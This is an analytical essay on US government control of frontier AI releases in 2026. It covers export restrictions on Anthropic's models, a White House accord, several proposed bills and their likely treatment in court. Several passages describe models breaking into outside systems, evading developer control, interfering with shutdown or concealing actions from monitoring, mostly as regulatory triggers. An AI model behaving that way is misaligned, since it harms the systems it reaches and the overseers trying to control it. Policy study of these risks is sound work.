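In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In December, Britain's AISI published tests of two OpenAI models, which suggests that some sharing with close allies continues.

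The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

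### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

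The accord followed a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. It mainly addresses models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, whereas the June restrictions concerned people misusing models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Still, the accord's text mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

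The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for the controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

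Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted on 6 December that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the published commitments makes a release depend on an auditor's findings, so a company could hire an auditor in December and launch a model in January before the audit was done.

### Is this licensing in practice?

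Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government's actions amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. He treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best models in one evening.

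Conner accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. But he objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that the government keeps its rules secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, made the same objection more bluntly: "No law. No process. No oversight" (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

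The administration relies on the text of the executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing, and on its statement that release decisions belong to the companies. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, which gives the administration's position some support. Lutnick also lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. When he first eased them, on 26 June, a Commerce spokesman stressed that the department had needed only two weeks and said it was protecting both security and the American lead. The framework also reportedly exempts every open-weight model and leaves out many companies with less advanced models, which a licensing system would not normally do.

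The two sides are partly describing different events. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic was legally under a licence requirement, since Lutnick's letter told it to apply for an "individually-validated license". That requirement applied only to Anthropic and has ended. No public order prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on the day it wanted. But OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused, and Altman's memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company alone chose the customers.

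The August framework is harder to judge because its text is secret. It would be strong evidence that the process is voluntary if a developer refused a request for early access and released its model without penalty, but neither side has pointed to such a case. Refusing would be particularly risky for Anthropic, because it promised to cooperate on future models and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if it broke that promise.

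## Which regulatory options does a government have?

The American process of 2026 rests on an unpublished framework and on what companies remember of the June letter to Anthropic. A government that wants clearer rules can choose among six direct measures. They differ in what sets them off, who has to prove something, and what happens if officials are slow. From roughly the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

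| Option | Trigger | Who has to prove what | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify or test | A planned release above a set threshold | The developer supplies the model and information, but need not prove it safe | Days to months | Officials may find a danger and have no power to stop the release |
| Waiting period | The same | Nobody, unless officials try to block the release | A fixed time, such as 30 days | Harmless models wait as long as dangerous ones |
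| Required access controls | A model's abilities | The developer shows that its controls meet a standard | Slow to write, then continuous | The standard goes out of date |
| Licence to release | A planned release | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | As slow as the licensing office | Officials can block a model by doing nothing |
| Emergency order | Signs of imminent danger from one model | The government shows the danger, before or soon after the order | Hours or days | It comes too late for weights that people have downloaded |
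| Export control | A foreign user or destination | The exporter applies for a licence and makes its case | Hours for a letter, months for a rule | Domestic users keep their access |

The burden of proof often decides the outcome, because the evidence about a new model is rarely conclusive. Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a model would help to cause a disaster. On that same evidence, the model stays available if the government has to show that a disaster is likely, but stays off the market if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%.

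### Tests and waiting periods

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 operations of training compute to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would prohibit developers from deploying such a system, including by open-source release, unless they comply. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

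Under the bill, the department would test each model and send the developer a report on its risks, and the developer could then release the model however bad the report was. But the bill sets no standard for when a developer has done enough to comply, and no deadline for the department to finish its tests. A hostile or understaffed department could therefore keep asking for more material and delay the release indefinitely.

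Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, described it as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation, and noted that it provided no new funding. Either reading is plausible because much depends on how the department would run the programme. Endless delay seems the likelier failure if there is no money for testers.

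A fixed waiting period avoids that problem. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, and if they still object, they have to ask a court to block the deal. A similar law for AI could make the 30-day preview in Executive Order 14409 compulsory. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. Because the wait would burden every covered developer, the law would need a trigger that leaves out most harmless models.

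### Access rules and licences

A rule on access controls requires operators to take certain measures for as long as a model is in service, such as checking identities or keeping records of dangerous requests. It suits risks that come from particular users. The regulator needs time to write the standard, but after that it doesn't have to approve each release. It does have to keep revising the standard, because a new jailbreak may defeat a filter that was good enough a month earlier.

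Licensing prohibits an activity until a regulator approves it. In the United States, for example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a similar model bill for AI. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the bill would have created a new agency, sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, and required developers of the riskier systems to get permits.

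A licence gives officials time to examine a model while its weights are still private. It also gives them an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the break-ins that a defensive tool would have prevented had it been released six months earlier. A law can counter this by setting a deadline after which the licence counts as granted, but then the licence works much like a waiting period.

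### Orders against one model

An emergency order applies to a single model that looks dangerous and leaves most others unaffected. Two House bills from July 2026 and a draft by Anthropic would each create the power to issue such orders, but under very different conditions.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a safety report by the time of release. Larger developers would also have to register, but this isn't a licence because the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration. The very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have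 to hire a government-licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh them. A bad report would not stop a release, and the bill itself sets no fine for ignoring the evaluator's advice.

To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of three parts in the incident:

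- It gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", it could exclude a series of smaller hacks. If criminals used a model in 500 ransomware attacks that each cost $4 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

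The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the case. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. The Secretary, whose department issued the order, would also rule on it within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could require structured access instead of a shutdown.

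Under the bill, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, which the next section covers. A judge would then decide only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. An order as short as the June restrictions on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. In return, the bill would forbid every official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might get around this by giving a different reason, such as the diversion to foreign military intelligence cited in the June letter.

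Representative Ted Lieu's bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require some AI companies to maintain the technical means to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut a system down. It covers companies that offer hosted access to AI systems with more than $100 million of computing behind them and that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means, but only after a "covered incident" outside testing. A system causes such an incident if it interferes with a lawful shutdown, conceals its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage also counts.

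This definition fits a model that misbehaves on its own better than one that people misuse. A model that helps a criminal write an exploit may not be hiding anything or resisting anyone, so the Secretary might have to wait until damage occurs before acting. An official could perhaps argue that any jailbroken model is pursuing an unintended goal, which would make the power very broad. The bill also sets no end date for an order, but the company could challenge the order directly in a federal appeals court without waiting for a second order.

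Anthropic's draft bill would require a court's approval before the government could restrict a model. The company was circulating the draft to congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for deaths and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft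 does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a safeguard against abuse. He compared the court's role to emergency procedures in workplace safety law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that even workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. For frontier models, he wants the government to take the model down before arguing the case.

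Events in June support both sides. Anthropic lost two products in an evening on weak evidence, and a judge might have prevented that. But if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it throughout a hearing. A provisional order that a judge had to review within a few days would address much of each side's concern, but none of the three texts guarantees this.

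### Comparing the texts

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What allows a restriction | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred | Failure to take part in testing | Imminent risk at the same levels as the FRONTIER Act |
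| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | The law itself bars deployment | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No set limit | Until the developer complies | As the court orders |
| How the developer can object | A hearing within the department, then a court after the final order | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, or an appeals court within 60 days | No special procedure | In court, before the order |
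| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | At least $1 million a day | The court enforces its own order |

Two of the texts depend heavily on outside evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license evaluators and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Victims of a disaster could sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct, which protects small firms from ruin but removes one reason to be careful. Hashim explains that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment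 better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Both texts would also override state laws on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The limits on states would have expired after three years, along with the audit rules, in the June discussion draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* called this perhaps the draft's most controversial provision. The July bill has no expiry date.

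In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Critics thought its draft did not meet that standard, and Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state law. He also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model.

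The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but never lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the Act to cover them again. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department propose any new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources saw only one bill as viable before 2027, an unfinished one from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report, disagreements with Anthropic at one point put the senators' agreement on hold. The company objected, among other things, to giving the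 Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models.

Anthropic has been criticized from both sides. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its dominance. By October, critics were complaining that its rules were too weak. Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft legislative text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

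### Export control and the AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls depend on who receives an item and where. The Commerce Department's most ambitious attempt to apply them to AI was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered both the chips used to train advanced models and the weights of finished models.

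For chips, the rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy them with few limits. Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced national caps, though companies that met strict security conditions could get more.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for trusted companies in the allied group. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting their export achieves little when anyone can download a better model. The rule covered only transfers of weights, so it did not stop foreigners from using hosted models.

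Companies could tell in advance what this rule required, and the exemption for weaker models would have expanded automatically as open-weight models improved. But hardly any model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, so the controls on weights applied to almost no models. Most of the opposition concerned chips. Nvidia warned that the caps would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and countries in the middle group resented being placed there.

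On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Thirteen months later, the same department used export law against two hosted models, without notice or a published threshold. The abandoned rule was complicated, but under it Anthropic would have known much more about what to expect.

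### Indirect routes

A government can also influence releases through **liability**, without ordering anyone to do anything. Liability takes effect after harm has occurred, and the victim usually has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the loss, which takes years. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, nevertheless drafted a bill around it. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency duties with a stronger role for the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. Transparency helps victims sue because they can compare what a developer did with what it had promised. Legislators could go further and make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. This would spare victims the hardest part of the proof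 but could deter useful releases.

**Compulsory insurance** makes developers pay some of the cost of an accident in advance. If an insurer estimates a 0.2% yearly chance that a model will cause a $10 billion loss, it would charge at least $20 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk with better filters could save about $10 million. The developer has to satisfy the insurer before release, so a private company does some of the checking. But insurers have few past claims to learn from and can't cover an enormous loss. For nuclear power, the US government dealt with this by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and capping their total liability. A cap for AI would leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

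A government can use **purchasing terms** to require outside tests, secure storage of weights or identity checks for the systems it buys, and the seller has to show that it meets them. Officials can change these terms much faster than Congress can pass a law. But a company that doesn't need the business can decline the contract, and a government may use its buying power to press a developer to loosen its limits, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

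**Conditions on public funding** can reach universities and small laboratories, which revenue thresholds miss. A government could require recipients of grants or free time on a public supercomputer to test a model before publishing its weights. Recipients would have to document the test, and the agency could withdraw its support if they didn't. Such conditions would barely affect the leading companies because they spend so much of their own money.

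A government can restrict **its own models** at once, without a trigger or proof. An agency that trains a hacking model can choose not to release it. This does nothing about equivalent models elsewhere. Secrecy also leaves people exposed when an agency finds flaws in software they use and saves those flaws for spying.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a large US company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to offer it as a hosted service from 1 April. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a hardened test network in 8 of 10 attempts, and experts need 20 hours to bypass the safeguards.

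Under a **testing duty** like the one in S. 2938, the government's testers discover both facts in March and report them. The company can launch on 1 April whether or not it strengthens its filters, but officials can at least warn hospitals and power companies before the launch.

Under a **licence**, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and 20 hours might not satisfy the agency. If the company spends April and May improving them, and the agency then allows vetted defenders to use the model from 1 June and the public from 1 August, defenders get a two-month lead over ordinary users. But if a foreign company publishes the weights of an equivalent model on 1 May, criminals can use that model a month before defenders can use the American one.

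If the government relies on an **emergency order** like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the company launches its model on 1 April. On 12 April an intelligence agency learns that a criminal group is using the model to prepare an attack on a regional power grid, which could kill more than 50 people. The Commerce Secretary limits the model to vetted defenders the same day. If the company requests a hearing on the last possible day, 22 April, the Secretary must rule by 22 May, and the order lapses on 27 May unless a final order replaces it. The criminals lose access within hours but keep any exploits they have saved. If the agency had not discovered the plan, the Secretary would have had little basis for an order, unless the company's evaluator had already warned of the danger.

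Small changes to the story alter which rule works best. If the company had planned to publish the weights on 1 April, the licence requirement would still have kept them private until the agency was satisfied, but the emergency order would have come 11 days after publication, too late for the copies already downloaded. If the company had used an older model to teach the new one and needed only 8 × 10^25 operations, neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered the new model, however well it could hack. A licensing law with a capability threshold could still have covered it if somebody had tested it.

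## Would a mandated restriction survive in a US court?

The US government has used one of these powers, export control, against a model already in use, and no court has ruled on whether the law allowed it. A developer could argue that Congress never gave officials the power they used, that the restriction violates freedom of speech, or that officials followed an unfair procedure. The first argument was strong against the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A statute that clearly granted the power would remove that argument, but the two constitutional arguments would remain.

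### The two grounds in the June letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine which exports need a licence. BIS usually adds an item to these controls by publishing a rule, but an is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received is private and takes effect at once. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies, including Nvidia in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letters to chip companies concerned particular customers in China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

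Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

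The second ground is a poor fit for an order that covered foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, and that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign spies. But that worry more easily justifies requiring a licence for users in Russia than for users in Canada, unless officials can show that Canadians were likely to pass the models on.

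The first ground has a procedural problem. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. He was contrasting is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b) but weaker for section 4817, because Congress wrote the process into that statute.

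### Is using a model an export?

If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Commerce therefore had to show that a model is technology and that letting a customer use it counts as a release.

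The regulations define technology, roughly, as information required to develop, produce or use another item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a model's weights, its outputs and access to it separately. The weights fit the definition best. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the people who could repair the model's safeguards. Some outputs might also qualify. Code that a model writes for a cyberattack, for example, could be information required to use a controlled hacking tool. Most outputs, such as a summary of a patient's notes, are unrelated to any controlled item. The letter named the two models as a whole, and according to Mayer Brown it did not identify any items that they were required to develop or use.

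Access is the hardest of the three to call an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not amount to a release. Customers of Fable 5 sent questions and got answers without seeing the weights or the code.

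The government's best reply is that a model's answers can give the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can use them to copy the model, as Anthropic itself has warned. Harvard Law Review objects that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet under the deemed-export rule, handing over object code is not a release. The possibility of copying a model therefore doesn't seem enough to make every chat with it a release.

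Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority "facially plausible". If some of a model's answers are controlled technology, its filters can't reliably stop them, and the operator can't tell which users are foreign, then blocking all foreign access may be the only way to prevent illegal exports. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical facts later. The argument depends on how badly the filters failed, which the government and Anthropic disputed. Judges often defer to officials on such questions. They are less likely to defer on what "export" means, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves.

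A bill before Congress also weakens the government's case. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending at the end of June, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers thought BIS didn't yet have that authority. The bill is only moderate evidence against the government, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts put little weight on unfinished bills. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to establish that a particular model was a controlled item.

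Other existing powers look no better. The president can use emergency economic powers to restrict dealings with foreigners, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred using them against "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. A published export rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with specified technical features in a temporary category of controlled items, so that every developer would know what was covered.

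### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, so the court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The US start-up was building Fable 5 into software that drafts legal documents and manages cases, and its Canadian developers lost access to the model. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported its further argument that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model.

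A week later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

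Legion would have faced a difficult case even if the order had lasted. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn badly reasoned decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from that review, so a challenger has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder. The government could therefore win in court with a fairly weak reading of the law, or withdraw an order before a judge rules and use the same power again later. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

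### The encryption cases

The free-speech argument goes back to a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Posting such software on the internet, where foreigners could download it, required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had devised an encryption method, sued for the right to publish his code. So did Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website to show how computers work.

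Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in May 1999. Two of the three judges found that cryptographers use source code to express and test their ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The third judge thought source code was a tool for building a machine that encrypts messages. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in Junger's case that the Constitution protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which only trained people can read, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the controls were justified.

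The government largely gave in in January 2000, when the Commerce Department began to let people post encryption source code without a licence as long as they told officials where to find it. The lawsuits were only part of the pressure, because software companies had complained for years that the controls were costing them sales to foreign competitors. No appeals court ruling that struck down the controls ever became final. The cases show that a court might treat a limit on publishing software as a limit on speech, but they don't establish a general right to publish software.

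The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in a later case, in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, but reasoned that the law targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than the ideas it expressed.

### Are model weights speech?

Weights resemble object code more than source code, because even an expert can't read the numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

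The most important recent ruling concerns 3D-printed guns. New Jersey made it a crime to provide unlicensed people in the state with computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) rejected that argument for a unanimous Third Circuit panel. Krause held that code can be speech, but that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use is not. An act isn't speech merely because people can learn from it.

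*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal article, describes the result as a new test with five factors. No court seems to have applied it to a model. For open weights, the factors point in different directions:

| Factor | For treating weights as speech | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Researchers can study weights with special software | Nobody can read them directly |
| How people use the code | Scientists repeat and check experiments on the model | Most users just run it |
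| Who is communicating with whom | A laboratory shares its work with other researchers | A company supplies a product, and the weights instruct a machine |
| Purpose | To let others test the claims in a paper | To do tasks, which may include writing exploits |
| What the code communicates | Evidence of how a model learns | No idea that a reader could take from the numbers |

A university that published weights with a paper on how the model works would have a better case than a company that released the same weights as a product. The gun company lost because it hadn't given the court enough facts about its files, so the court did not decide whether New Jersey's law could apply to expressive code.

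The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that communicative code should count as speech from the start, as in Junger's case, and that judges should consider its function only when they ask whether a restriction is justified. The Third Circuit instead makes the publisher prove that the code is expressive before the government has to defend its law. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond in September. If the justices take the case, their ruling could decide how much protection open-weight developers have.

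### Banning publication in advance

A prior restraint is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are particularly hostile to such restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

The closest precedent for restricting dangerous technical information is United States v. The Progressive. In 1979 the magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March because of the possible consequences of nuclear war. In September a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine soon printed the article. No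 appeals court ruled on the order.

The Progressive case gives the government some support, because a judge blocked publication when the possible harm was extreme. But the order covered a single article about the hydrogen bomb, and it became pointless within months when someone else published similar information. A ban on releasing model weights could become pointless too if a foreign company released an equivalent model.

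If weights count as speech, much would depend on how lawmakers write the restriction. Courts are stricter about laws aimed at ideas than about laws aimed at other effects. A rule covering any model able to break into a hardened network without human help would target what the model does, so the government would have to show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A temporary delay while companies repaired known flaws would have a fair chance of surviving, much better than that of a permanent ban on publishing every model above a compute threshold, because the ban would cover many models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

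A licence also needs procedural limits. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected. The Ninth Circuit faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards, in an opinion that was later withdrawn. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city didn't need these safeguards for park permits it issued without regard to what people wanted to say. A government would therefore argue that a test of hacking skill is more like a park permit than film censorship. It would be unwise to rely on this argument, and a short deadline with fast court review would make the law safer from challenge whether or not courts accepted it.

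### Limits on a hosted service

Rules about who may use a hosted model should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because they leave the developer free to publish its research and still let vetted researchers use the model. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, even though the checks also burdened adults, who have a right to see the material. A court would probably be at least as willing to uphold identity checks for a model that can write working exploits.

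In 2025 the court also upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or see it banned. The justices accepted that the law might burden speech, but found that the risk of China collecting data on 170 million Americans justified it. They gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security. A private letter from one official would be entitled to less weight than a law Congress passed after debating the danger, especially if the letter restricted an American company over a danger that rival products also posed.

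Some restrictions on a hosted model would still raise serious free-speech problems. For example, a court would probably treat a law as censorship of a subject if it stopped a model from explaining how a famous computer worm spread, which anyone can look up in a textbook. A law that stopped unverified users from having the model attack a live network would instead regulate an act. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights against limits based on nationality, but foreign residents can, and so can Americans who want to receive the model's answers.

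### Notice, reasons and the chance to object

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking a person's property or liberty without due process of law, and this protects companies too. Courts decide how much process an order needs by weighing the owner's loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. In an emergency, officials can act before a hearing as long as one follows promptly. This standard would matter a great deal under the FRONTIER Act because developers could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

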